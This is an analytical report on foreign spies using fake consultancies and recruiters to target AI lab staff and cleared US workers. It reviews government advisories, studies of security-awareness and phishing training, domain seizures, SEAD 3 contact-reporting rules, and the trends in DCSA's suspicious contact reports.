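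The most sweeping advice comes from Roman Rozhavsky, head of counterintelligence at the FBI, in a video that the FBI (2026) posted in March. Rozhavsky describes recruiters who pay a few hundred or a few thousand dollars for a white paper on geopolitics, then try to get classified information or trade secrets from the writer. According to an automated summary, Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), he says that a person who asks for a white paper or a consultation is usually a foreign intelligence officer or an agent of one. That cannot be true of consulting requests in general, since investors and companies pay specialists for their views every day.

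| Advisory | Audience | What should prompt action | What to do | Where to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes bulletin, June 2026 | Mainly government and military staff, plus anyone with privileged information | Paid analysis that moves towards non-public information | Ask for guidance | Employer's security office, then the national agency |
| NCSC on federal employees, April 2025 | Current and former US officials, and their employers | Six red flags | Verify the sender, research the firm, get outside work approved | FBI and the networking site |
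| NCSC on academia, August 2025 | US students, researchers and universities | Unusual questions, consulting offers or invitations | Check partners, decide what not to discuss | Campus police, research security office or FBI |
| NPSA campaign, since 2021 | Civil servants, and company or university staff with sensitive technology | An unfamiliar or suspicious profile | Recognise, realise, report, remove | Security manager and the networking site |
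| FBI video, March 2026 | Government and private-sector staff in sensitive roles | An offer to pay for consulting or a white paper | Treat it as possible recruitment | Local FBI office |

Secure Innovation, the Five Eyes guidance for technology firms, is written for companies and investors rather than individual employees. NCSC's *Resources* page lists the US documents from October 2024, which include a quick start guide, worked scenarios, and separate guides to travel and due diligence (checks on a prospective partner or investor). A lab's management could use them to set policy, but an engineer who receives a strange message needs something shorter.

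Some official warnings contain no instructions. After the arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said in a television interview that private companies "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). Most AI companies were already wary, and Clayton did not say in the interview whom their staff should call.

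### Which advice fits an AI researcher

The British campaign's intended audience most closely matches AI lab staff. It explicitly includes people in companies and universities who have access to commercially sensitive technology. The American edition, the FBI's *Think Before You Link*, also covers private-sector employees with sensitive technology or research. Both tell people who are contacted to go to a security officer, and a large AI lab has one. At a start-up without a security team, an American employee can go to the local FBI office.

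The Five Eyes bulletin applies to anyone with "privileged information", but almost all its examples come from government. An engineer who trains language models is unlikely to apply for a job analysing Indo-Pacific defence. The five stages still apply if the policy report is replaced with a technical overview. A recruiter could ask for a survey of published training methods, then a comparison of how leading labs use them, and finally unpublished results from the engineer's own team.

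Some of the warning signs work badly in the AI industry, where remote work is common and so are salaries that would look absurdly high to a civil servant. Advice to keep a security clearance off a public profile doesn't help a researcher who has no clearance and whose name and employer appear on her papers.

Officials also benefit from the markings on classified documents. Lab researchers often have no such guide, and they can't notice that a question has gone too far if nobody has told them where the limit is. NCSC's instruction to employers to leave no grey areas may therefore be more useful to a lab than any list of suspicious phrases.

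Labs could also easily adopt the rule about outside work. If staff must clear paid consulting in advance, they only have to notice that someone is offering them money, not work out whether that person is a spy. The rule would inconvenience honest clients, who have to wait for an answer, and researchers who would rather not tell their employer about every small job.

### Four messages to an engineer

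Suppose that Hannah, an engineer who makes finished models cheaper to run, hears from a cover company posing as a consultancy in Lisbon. The sender first praises her latest paper and calls her the ideal expert for an unnamed client. In the second message, the sender offers $1,500 for a three-page overview of published methods, which she can write at home, says only two places are left, and asks to continue on Signal that evening. In the third, ten days after the first, the sender thanks her for the overview and confirms payment, which comes from the account of a man she has never heard of. In the fourth, the sender offers $4,000 for a report on the methods her own team uses and the ones it gave up on.

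In the same month, a recruiter for a real start-up writes to Hannah. In the first message, the recruiter praises the same paper and says Hannah is at the top of the list, but doesn't name the client. In the second, the recruiter describes a remote job at twice Hannah's salary, with a single opening and a bonus for accepting this month, and asks to switch to WhatsApp straight away. When Hannah asks who the client is, the recruiter names the start-up in a third message and sets a paid exercise on public data. Three weeks after first contact, the recruiter sends a fourth message with a written offer and a reminder not to bring any of her employer's files or code.

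| NCSC red flag | False consultancy | Genuine recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Too good to be true | Message 2: a high fee for easy work at home | Message 2: a remote job at twice her salary |
| Flattery | Message 1 | Message 1 |
| Scarcity | Message 2: two places left | Message 2: one opening and a bonus for speed |
| Urgency | Message 2: Signal that evening | Message 2: WhatsApp straight away |
| Expedited timelines | Message 3: paid within ten days | Message 4: an offer within three weeks |
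| Requests that become sensitive | Message 4: her team's methods | None |

After two messages, each sender has raised four flags. The final counts are six and five, so counting flags would barely distinguish a spy from a recruiter. The flag that distinguishes them appears only in the fourth message, after Hannah has written one report and taken the money.

Other advisories suggest earlier checks. The Government of Canada lists payment from an account with no clear connection to the company as a warning sign, which Hannah could have spotted at the third message. The British campaign warns about unspecified clients, so she could have asked both senders for the client's name after the second message. Only the recruiter could have named a company she could verify. An honest investment fund may refuse to identify itself, and a cover company may invent a client, but a refusal still gives her a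 reason to stop or to ask her security team before she writes anything.

A single warning sign proves little. LinkedIn's analysis of scams it had removed found that harmful contacts were twice as likely to ask to move the conversation elsewhere, according to Onrec. That figure concerns fraud, and spies may behave differently. If it also holds for spies, a request to change apps would raise the chance that a sender is hostile from the one in 200 assumed earlier to about one in 100. That would be reason to ask about the client, but hardly enough to accuse the sender.

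If a lab had told Hannah to ignore anyone with four flags, it would have protected its methods, but she would have missed a good job offer. Government agencies face the same problem when they hire. In *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, Kyzer (2026) urges them to recognise the risks of false recruitment without making it harder to attract the people they need.

### When the false messages are well written

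Clumsy language used to help people spot false job offers. In November 2025 Britain's security minister said MI5 had identified two LinkedIn profiles that acted for China's Ministry of State Security. Simon Whelband, a parliamentary researcher, said he had received a job offer in poor English from one of the profiles, according to Antena 3's *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*, a Romanian account of the BBC's report. The Canadian government still lists spelling and grammatical mistakes among the typical features of a false job advertisement.

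A language model can remove those mistakes in seconds. Rozhavsky warns that intelligence officers can also use AI to automate conversations. In a summary of his video on Mondaq, the law firm Steptoe explains that fraudulent companies and their messages now often look credible and contain no errors. In at least one reported case, a chatbot helped with recruitment itself. According to Frudd, Anthropic found that an operation linked to China had used its model Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies.

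Poor English was never a fair test of a message, because it cast suspicion on honest people writing in a second language, who make up a large part of the AI research community. They can now polish their messages with the same tools that foreign actors use, so the quality of the English is weak evidence about the sender.

Photographs have become less useful too. The British campaign recommends a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared online. This can expose a stolen portrait, but a newly generated face has no earlier copies to find. The people behind the 13 seized websites used both stolen and generated faces, according to *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China's Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. They were not always careful, and the supposed staff of one firm had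 the same names as characters in the comedy film *Anchorman*.

The FBI brochure says a malicious profile typically combines a common Western first name with a non-Western surname. A good share of the staff at American AI labs have such names, so this sign, like a rule based on nationality, would cast suspicion on many legitimate contacts.

Software can improve a recruiter's writing, but it can't as easily hide what he wants, because he eventually has to ask for something the target isn't free to give, and he usually has to pay her. Checking his identity takes more care than it used to, because some of the people behind the seized websites used the names of real people, who would have turned up in a search. NCSC's advice to verify a stranger through other means still works if the recipient looks up the stranger's employer independently and calls its published number, rather than one in the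 message.

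## Do warnings change what people do?

In 2020, behavioural psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, tested whether employees would report a suspicious recruiter. They picked 300 people at random from a medium-sized company in the Washington area and sent them three LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. They modelled the messages on ones that real adversaries had sent and made each more forward than the last. MITRE's short public account, *Economic Espionage*, puts the share who reported the recruiter to security at "no more than 39%". *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024) gives 35% for the same experiment.

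The psychologists then invited people who had reported and people who had not to an hour-long interview and a 109-item questionnaire. The two groups differed in their attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The team used the answers to test common explanations for not reporting: distrust of the reporting system, worries about anonymity, fear of retaliation, and low expectations of what security would do. MITRE's public account gives no results for these. According to MITRE's *Media & Publications*, the team keeps most of its insider-threat research private because of its sponsors' sensitivities and to avoid helping adversaries.

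The experiment covered one company, and staff at an AI lab in San Francisco may behave differently. It also had no comparison group, such as half of the 300 receiving a warning and the rest receiving none. The result therefore shows how many people report an approach under ordinary conditions, but not whether a warning would have raised the number.

### Why people stay silent

A real recruitment campaign got an even weaker response at MITRE itself. In March 2022, 57 employees, 25 of them AI specialists, received the same email from someone at a "consulting company that integrates the world's top talents". MITRE linked it to a foreign talent recruitment programme, a state scheme that pays researchers abroad for their work or knowledge. Only three people reported the email, according to a MITRE security director who described the case to a National Academies roundtable (Massey, 2023). Others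 said they had deleted it, ignored it or never seen it.

Someone who deletes a message like this has given nothing away, so a low reporting rate doesn't mean that many people were recruited. But security can't warn colleagues about a campaign it hasn't heard of. Even a low rate may be enough to alert security when a recruiter writes to many people. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one will is about 95% with 57 recipients, but only 5% with one.

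Caputo and her colleagues describe reporting in steps borrowed from research on why bystanders do or don't help in an emergency. A person has to notice something, see it as a risk, feel responsible for reporting it, work out how, and then do it. The MITRE employees who never saw the email stopped at the first step. Those who deleted it may have recognised a dubious offer and given it no further thought. A list of red flags helps with the second step but does little for someone who already finds the message suspicious and assumes the security team has more important work.

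Researchers at Carleton University in Canada found another obstacle when they interviewed people from 16 financial services organisations. *The pull to do nothing would be strong* (Holden, Munro and colleagues, 2025) describes confusion about how reporting works, and some participants gave contradictory answers about whether they would report. Employees wanted to report worrying behaviour, "but not at their own expense". The interviews concerned reports about co-workers, which can damage a colleague's career and a friendship. An employee who reports a stranger on LinkedIn faces neither problem, though she may have to admit that she answered some of his questions. WaterISAC's *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (2024) lists the researchers' remedies, including clear and consistently applied policies, continuing training and incentives for people who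 report.

### Campaigns that nobody has evaluated

Government campaigns rarely offer incentives. *What (if any) behaviour change techniques do government-led cybersecurity awareness campaigns use?*, by van Steen, Norris and colleagues, examined the materials of 17 campaigns from several countries, including security campaigns by the British agency behind "Think Before You Link". All 17 tried to educate people, nine also tried to persuade them, and six offered training with specific guidance. None rewarded secure behaviour or removed obstacles to it. Much of the material repeated one message across posters, leaflets and similar items.

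The team found published measurements of effectiveness for only two campaigns, both American. Those measurements covered things like website visits and corporate partnerships, not what people did afterwards. Most of the 17 campaigns dealt with passwords, fraud and viruses, so they are only loosely comparable to warnings about spies. But they show that a government can easily spend money on awareness without learning whether it worked. The British government's Cyber Aware campaign reportedly cost £12 million, or more than £6 for each visitor to its website.

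No evaluation of "Think Before You Link" appears to be public, five years after its launch. Employers can do their own using two of the agency's documents. CPNI's *Has It Worked?* (2021) explains how to evaluate an internal security campaign, and the NPSA briefing pack tells employers to record baseline figures and then run surveys or focus groups. Some employers may have results that they haven't published. The closest public work is a Northumbria University study from 2022 and 2023, described on ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism site. It looked at counter-terrorism campaigns and some of NPSA's public products, including unintended effects on minority groups. Anyone evaluating campaigns about foreign spies ought to check for such effects too.

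*Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK* (Button, Shepherd and Jung, 2025) reports a survey, taken while the campaign was running, of 2,000 professionals who use social media for work. It judged a quarter of them to be poorly prepared because they either didn't check connection requests or accepted them despite risky features. The University of Portsmouth's announcement of the survey, *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025), concludes that the "self-policing approach" many agencies promote isn't working well. The survey can't show this, because it didn't compare people who had seen the campaign with similar people who hadn't. The share of careless users could have been even higher without the campaign.

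The survey also found that people who prefer to connect with others like themselves tend to reject profiles with signs of espionage, while people who are open to social difference are more likely to accept them. Advice based on this finding would have the same fault as a rule based on nationality.

The evidence from universities has the same gap. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), Deanna Caputo of MITRE said that no passively collected data show whether research security initiatives succeed.

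### Practice works better than slides

Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff ran the trial closest to the problem an AI lab faces. They recruited 72 MITRE employees, many of them active networkers, and randomly assigned half to read slides on security and elicitation. The other half read the same slides, then practised for about five weeks by judging nine messages, some suspicious and some harmless. Each week the researchers told them which messages they had judged correctly and why.

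The researchers then told both groups that the study was over, but over the next 12 months they kept sending messages from invented senders, 12 of them suspicious and five harmless. The employees who had practised reported 54.7% of the suspicious messages, compared with 31.0% for those who had only read slides. The advantage showed no clear sign of fading during the year.

Practice also led to more false alarms. The practised group reported 18.2% of the harmless messages, about twice the slides group's 8.5%, while its reporting rate for suspicious messages was about three-quarters higher. On Caputo and colleagues' index of how well each group told the two kinds apart, where zero means no better than chance, the practised group scored 1.39 and the slides group 1.02. But the researchers weighted the rates by the number of messages of each kind, which is unusual. The standard formula, applied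 to the group averages, gives about 1.03 and 0.88. Practice seems to have made people much more willing to report messages but only slightly better at telling which ones were suspicious.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many messages are hostile. The lab imagined earlier receives 1,000 messages a year, five of them hostile. At the trial's rates, practice would lead its staff to report about one more hostile message a year and nearly 100 more harmless ones. The researchers call a false alarm the least serious kind of error, which is fair if a security officer can close the report in a few minutes, but much less so if the lab blocks the sender or opens a file on the employee.

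The harmless messages were also fairly easy to recognise. One was a general invitation to join ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists. A personal note from a genuine recruiter who won't name the client would be a harder test and might cause more false alarms.

The trial has other limits. Each group had only 36 people, all volunteers at a defence research organisation. The practised group spent more time on the subject, so the extra time may have helped as much as the feedback. Both groups read the slides, so the trial can't show whether slides are better than nothing.

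### What phishing trials can tell a lab

Studies of phishing training are far larger. In phishing, an attacker sends a deceptive message, usually to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password. Employers test staff with imitation phishing messages and often show a training page to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed a randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent them ten different imitation phishing messages. Four groups saw some form of training when they clicked, while the control group saw only an error page. Training lowered the average failure rate by just 2%. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

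More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, repeated the test with 12,511 people at a US financial technology firm and also found the training ineffective. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) instead reports a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months of continuous training with immediate feedback, but its researchers could not fully rule out other causes, such as hiring and holiday periods. Differences between the imitation messages can also outweigh the effect of training. In the San Diego trial, 1–2% of recipients fell for dull messages and more than 30% fell for the most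 effective ones. If a company sent easier-to-spot messages each month, its results would improve even if nobody had learned anything.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, followed 19,341 employees at a large US university through 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the team estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Perhaps clicking with no real consequences made some people bolder. Training pages that urged people to report suspicious messages, or that explained how attackers play on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the effect.

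| Study | Participants | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues | 72 MITRE employees | Randomised trial of practice against slides | 54.7% of suspicious messages reported with practice, 31.0% with slides |
| Ho and colleagues | More than 19,500 hospital staff | Randomised trial of training against none | Failure rate 2% lower with training |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 people at a financial technology firm | Experiment repeating earlier work | Training ineffective |
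| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 university staff | Statistical analysis of campaign records | A click followed by training made the next click 1.4–7.1 points likelier |
| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | Staff of one organisation | Failure rates during a year of training | Susceptibility down 52% in six to eight months |

The lesson about attention probably also applies to a slow, flattering approach by a person. If hospital staff close a training page within ten seconds, a busy researcher is unlikely to study a poster about LinkedIn. Telling people exactly what to do probably helps here too. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which emails that only warned of consequences for failing the next test worked as well as training. A short reminder just before a big conference might therefore work better than an annual course.

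The click rates can't be applied directly to false recruiters, because a phishing message needs only one careless moment, while a recruiter needs the target to keep talking for weeks. That gives the target time to look up the company or ask a colleague, but it also gives her time to grow to like the recruiter. Once he has paid her, she would also be embarrassed to report him. An email filter can check a link for malware, but it can't detect a false recruiter from a compliment about the target's latest paper.

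Researchers have measured reports and clicks much better than leaks. In the MITRE trial, participants replied to 1.3% of suspicious messages after practice and 3.9% after slides, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial didn't follow anyone through months of friendly conversation, so it is weak evidence about whether training would stop an engineer from telling a likeable consultant too much.

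### Taking the fake recruiter offline

A warning works only if the target notices something, whereas the FBI's seizure of the 13 fake recruiters' websites on 10 June 2026 didn't depend on the target. In its announcement, the Justice Department says the people behind the sites used them in a conspiracy to commit bribery, identity theft and international money laundering. According to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026), prosecutors said the firms had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive information. If so, the scheme worked on some of the people the government warns most often.

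The FBI's seizure of the firms' websites protects jobseekers even if they have never read an advisory. It may also help people already talking to one of the firms, because the FBI replaced the websites with notices of the takeover. A recruit who checks her client's website now finds a warning about that client when she has reason to read it.

But the scheme had already run for about two and a half years. The seizure covered domain names, which are cheap to replace. MITRE's researchers set up nine for their trial with a company credit card. Seizing domains would not have stopped a recruiter who used only LinkedIn and a telephone, or one who worked through a real company. Networking sites can act faster and on a larger scale. LinkedIn stopped 37 million fake profiles in the first half of 2020, according to techUK, though most presumably had nothing to do with spying. Button and his colleagues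 want regulation to make such companies do more.

Removal can also harm honest people, because a small consultancy that loses its website or LinkedIn account may lose its clients. The FBI had to support its request for seizure warrants with an affidavit, but a networking site can delete an account under its own rules. Vague job descriptions and unnamed clients shouldn't be enough to justify seizing a website or deleting an account.

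Warnings and removals can reinforce each other. Investigators need people to report false firms, and the FBI asks the public for information in its announcement. No published data show whether approaches became rarer after the seizure. It would be hard to tell from reports alone, because the Five Eyes bulletin had come out only a week earlier.

### Why more reports may not mean more spies

After the recruitment email of March 2022, MITRE ran an awareness campaign, and reports of suspicious emails rose by 39%. Massey presents this as evidence that awareness improves reporting. The campaign may well have improved reporting, but the rise could also have come from more suspicious emails arriving or from staff starting to report harmless ones.

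The total depends on four numbers:

reports = (hostile messages × share reported) + (harmless messages × share reported)

A security office sees the total number of reports and, if its investigators are good, some of the split between hostile and harmless messages. It doesn't see the messages that nobody reported. Suppose that staff at the lab with 1,000 unexpected messages report two of the five hostile ones and 50 of the 995 harmless ones, making 52 reports. A 39% rise would bring the total to about 72. If staff kept reporting at the same rates, that would take 50 more hostile messages, raising their number from five to 55. If the messages stayed the same, staff would only have to report 7% of the harmless ones instead of 5%. When hostile messages are rare, a small change in how often staff report harmless ones can therefore look like a large rise in hostile contact.

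Estimates of hostile approaches can mislead in the same way. The University of Portsmouth's 2025 announcement cites MI5 reports that fake recruiters working for the Chinese government had contacted more than 20,000 people in Britain, up from the figure of 10,000 reported in 2021. Some of the increase could come from investigators looking harder or more people coming forward.

A lab could separate these explanations by warning randomly chosen teams immediately and the rest six months later. An increase in approaches from outside should affect both groups about equally, so a difference between them during those six months would come from the warning. Randomising by team would work better than randomising by individual, because colleagues who sit near each other talk about odd messages. Van Steen and colleagues recommend similar tests for government campaigns, using small samples in which researchers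 control who sees the material and then measure behaviour.

The lab would also need to send test messages, both suspicious and harmless, as in the MITRE trial. Since it knows how many of each it sent, it can measure the share of each that staff report. It can then estimate the number of real approaches. If staff report 40% of suspicious test messages and investigators confirm four reported approaches as real in a year, there were probably about ten. If the next year's figures are 60% and six, there were still about ten, and the whole increase in reports came from vigilance. This works only if the test messages resemble the real ones and investigators can tell which reports are hostile. Even then, the estimate would be rough with numbers this small.

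The study would have to be much larger than MITRE's. A lab that sent each person one test message would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 35% to 45%. It would need more if it randomised whole teams. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reporting such experiments like medical trials, with a diagram showing how many people the researchers assigned, followed up and analysed. Otherwise a company could leave out a department that did badly, or lose track of employees who resigned halfway through, without readers noticing.

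Test messages also have drawbacks. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which employees valued phishing exercises as a chance to learn, and others that found stress, lost time and fatigue from too many warnings. Fake job offers could do more harm, because a researcher who has fallen for one may ignore the next genuine offer. A lab should also count how many real invitations its staff answer before and after a campaign. If they have stopped answering recruiters and conference organisers altogether, the campaign has lost the lab some of the contacts it depends on.

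## Which US workers must report foreign contacts, and does the duty work?

More than a million employees of US contractors, at 12,000 sites, hold security clearances, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. Federal rules require them to report certain foreign contacts, and those who don't can lose their clearances. Government staff who hold clearances or sensitive posts have similar duties. At an AI company, the same rules apply only to employees with clearances, however valuable their uncleared colleagues' work is.

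Most of these duties come from two documents. A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, sets out what contractors must report about approaches to their cleared staff. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out what individuals must report about their own contacts, travel and relationships. The directive took effect in June 2017, and the regulation extended it to contractors' staff in February 2021.

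### What triggers a report

The regulation (current text in eCFR's *Reporting requirements*) requires contractors to report any attempt to gain unauthorised access to classified information or to elicit information from a cleared employee. This applies "regardless of nationality", whether the attempt comes from a foreign official or an American go-between. The wording on elicitation isn't limited to classified information, so persistent questions about a cleared engineer's unpublished commercial work could qualify. Contractors must also report any contact which suggests that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit a cleared employee.

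Under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017), the duty to report depends much more on who the other person is. Cleared individuals must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence entity. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and any contact with a foreign national "that involves the exchange of personal information". People with access to Secret or Top Secret information must report attempts by anyone, including journalists, to get classified or legally protected information from them. Those with Top Secret access must also report, among other things, foreign bank accounts and any foreign national who lives with them for more than 30 days.

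The directive defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or US national, including a permanent resident who has lived in California for 20 years. It exempts "limited or casual public contact" and lets each agency set its own rules for contacts at work. It doesn't define personal information, so two parents who swap phone numbers at a school gate might have exchanged some. ClearanceJobs' *Has the Definition of a Reportable Foreign Contact Changed* (2019) says this wording was new in 2017. Some intelligence agencies already made staff report even passive social media connections with foreigners, a rule that ClearanceJobs calls arguably overkill but at least clear.

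In a field as international as AI, a literal reading of the reporting duty would require many reports. A cleared researcher who attended a conference in her own time and exchanged personal phone numbers with ten foreign scientists might have to file ten reports, even though none of the contacts was suspicious.

| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to elicit information from a cleared employee | Contractor, to DCSA | No number of days given |
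| Possible espionage at a contractor's site | Contractor, to the nearest FBI field office, with a copy to DCSA | "Promptly", in writing |
| Contact with a suspected intelligence service, or a close tie to a foreign national | Individual, to the agency behind the clearance; contractor staff go through their security officer | Beforehand, or as soon as possible after it starts |
| Private foreign travel | Individual, by the same route | Beforehand, usually with approval; changes to the itinerary within five business days of return |
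| Unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico | Individual, by the same route | Within five business days of return |

The travel rule was the hardest to introduce. Contractors and the Defense Department both saw that having a million people enter every holiday in a government database would burden employees and security staff. The department gave companies an extra 18 months, until 24 August 2022, to comply with this part alone, according to DCSA's *SEAD3 Reporting Desktop Aid for Cleared Industry*. Agencies may also go beyond the common rules, as some of the nuclear weapons laboratories' contact rules have done. Agency heads can prohibit some travel altogether, according to ODNI's briefing on the directive, *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*.

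Someone who breaks the directive's rules faces administrative action, which can include losing their clearance and any job that requires it. Contractors must have policies for disciplining employees who break the regulation, including a graduated scale of penalties for security violations. DCSA can also invalidate a company's facility clearance, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The company then can't receive new classified contracts until it fixes the problem, and DCSA can revoke the clearance if it doesn't. Neither the regulation's reporting section nor the directive sets a fine or prison term for failing to report a contact.

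### From an engineer's inbox to the FBI

Suppose Owen, who has a Secret clearance, writes navigation software for military drones. A consultancy in Dubai emails him and offers $500 for an hour's conversation about the civilian drone market. The consultancy doesn't ask for anything classified, so the directive's rule on attempts to obtain protected information doesn't clearly apply. Owen must report the offer under the directive if he suspects an intelligence service is behind it. His employer's duty to report is wider, because it covers any contact that suggests someone may be targeting him.

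Owen reports the email to his facility security officer, who runs security at a cleared site. Under the directive, a report of an attempt to obtain protected information should include the date, the names, the method of contact, the sender's electronic address, the kind of information sought and the matter's current status. Owen can supply most of this by forwarding the email, and he doesn't have to prove that the consultancy is fake.

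If the officer finds the email suspicious, she sends DCSA a suspicious contact report. If she thinks it may involve espionage, she must also write to the nearest FBI field office and give DCSA a copy. She can phone the FBI first, but she must still report in writing, even if the agent isn't interested.

At DCSA, the report goes to an industrial security representative, who also inspects sites like Owen's. Counterintelligence specialists work in the same regional offices. They may know that the consultancy has written to engineers at four other companies, which neither Owen nor his security officer could have discovered. The chance to connect reports like this is probably the best argument for sending in one that looks trivial by itself. DCSA then decides whether the contact likely involved a foreign attempt to get protected information or technology. It can bring in the FBI, which can open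 a criminal case and make arrests.

The FBI may now have fewer people to receive such cases. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026) cites five anonymous people familiar with the matter, who say many of the 56 field offices have filled only 50% to 60% of their counterintelligence posts. They also say managers moved agents to violent crime and immigration. An FBI spokesperson called this false and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people, including staff from partner agencies.

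Owen may never learn whether the consultancy was real, because the regulation's reporting section doesn't require anyone to tell him. Some outcomes have to stay secret, but people who hear nothing back miss the kind of feedback that employees got in the MITRE trial.

The regulation may also give Owen a reason to keep quiet. The officer who takes his report must tell DCSA about "adverse information" on cleared employees. If Owen had already spent an hour on the phone with the consultant and said more than he should have, his honest account could count against him. However, contractors can't base adverse reports on rumour or innuendo, and the government can withhold a source's identity if it has expressly promised the source confidentiality. Courts have also protected contractors from employees' defamation claims over reports the government required. That protection makes it easier for a company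 to report, but it doesn't help an employee who fears losing his clearance.

The consultant has less protection. If he really was researching the civilian drone market, a US security agency may now have his name and address in a file about suspected foreign collection. The reporting section describes no way for him to learn of the report or respond to it.

### The annual figures

DCSA summarises the reports in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, an annual publication. Each edition is dated a year later than the fiscal year it covers. The 2025 edition, published in January 2026, covers fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. The 2026 edition, published in September 2026, covers fiscal 2025. Because both came out in 2026, it's easy to attach a figure to the wrong year.

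| Fiscal year of the data | Suspicious contact reports | Incidents identified | Incidents per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly 24,000 | "Thousands" | – |
| 2023 | Over 28,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | Over 32,000 | 2,700 | About 8 |
| 2025 | Over 22,000 | About 2,900 | About 13 |

The 2021 figures come from HS Today's *Targeting U.S. Technologies*. The 2025 totals are the same in ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026) and Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* (2026).

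The 22,000 reports average fewer than two per site, or about one for every 45 cleared employees. Many don't begin with an approach to an individual. Web forms accounted for 14% of the methods of contact in 2025, and academic résumés for 15%.

DCSA counts an "incident" here when it judges that a foreign entity was probably after protected information or technology, which doesn't mean spying was proven. In fiscal 2021, a third of the attempts DCSA identified were résumé submissions, many from students who wanted to do postgraduate research at US centres involved in sensitive work. DCSA attributed nearly 27% of suspicious contacts that year to individuals from the Near East and from South and Central Asia who were seeking degrees or jobs. Some may have been acting for a government, but students who only want to study in the US also have to send résumés, and the published totals don't show how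 many of the contacts were of this kind.

By fiscal 2025, approaches to experts had overtaken résumés as the most common method, rising to 28% from the 21% DCSA reported for 2024. If both percentages refer to identified incidents, the number of these approaches grew from roughly 570 to 810. According to ExecutiveGov, foreign entities often used consultations, peer reviews and conference invitations to reach cleared specialists, and AI-enabled software was among the technologies they pursued. AI researchers without clearances receive the same kinds of invitation, but these are usually genuine.

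### Why the yield rose

The share of reports that became incidents rose from about 8% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025. A security manager might conclude that staff had become better at recognising spies, or that spies had become more active.

These figures are weak evidence of more spying. Identified incidents rose by only 200, or 7%, while reports fell by about 10,000, or 31%. The yield would have risen to about 12% even if DCSA had identified 2,700 incidents again in 2025, so the fall in reports accounts for roughly four-fifths of the increase.

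Company security officers may have stopped sending DCSA obvious junk, such as mass mailings and hopeless job applications. That could explain why reports that did not become incidents fell from about 29,300 to 19,100. Résumés were also no longer the top-ranked method of approach in the 2026 edition, which fits this explanation. But the ranking covers only the attempts DCSA identified, so it is weak evidence about what companies stopped reporting.

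Employees could instead have become less willing to report anything. Incidents would then probably fall too, unless hostile approaches increased enough to offset the drop in reporting. Suppose that staff reported 40% of hostile approaches in 2024 and 30% in 2025, and that DCSA recognised every one they reported. Its totals would then imply that hostile approaches rose from 6,750 to nearly 9,700. Security would have worsened while the yield improved, and the published figures can't rule this out.

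DCSA might also have changed what it counts. Its officials have described similar volumes of reports quite differently. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, David Cattler, then the agency's director, said in August 2025 that it had received over 32,000 reports in the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious. That is 9% to 12%, compared with 8% for the 2,700 "identified" incidents in the annual publication. In Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*, an agency official named Redding says that 30,000 contacts a year yield 4,000 or 5,000 "credible reports of enemy activity", or 13% to 17%. "Serious", "credible" and "identified" may be different categories, and a change of definition could shift the yield as much as it shifted between 2024 and 2025.

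DCSA carried out nearly as many inspections in fiscal 2025 as in 2024, so a sudden drop in supervision probably didn't cause the fall in reports. The agency's campaign urging contractors' staff to file more reports began in January 2026, too late to affect either year. It may raise the total for fiscal 2026, and if most of the extra reports describe harmless contacts, the yield will fall again even though nothing has gone wrong.

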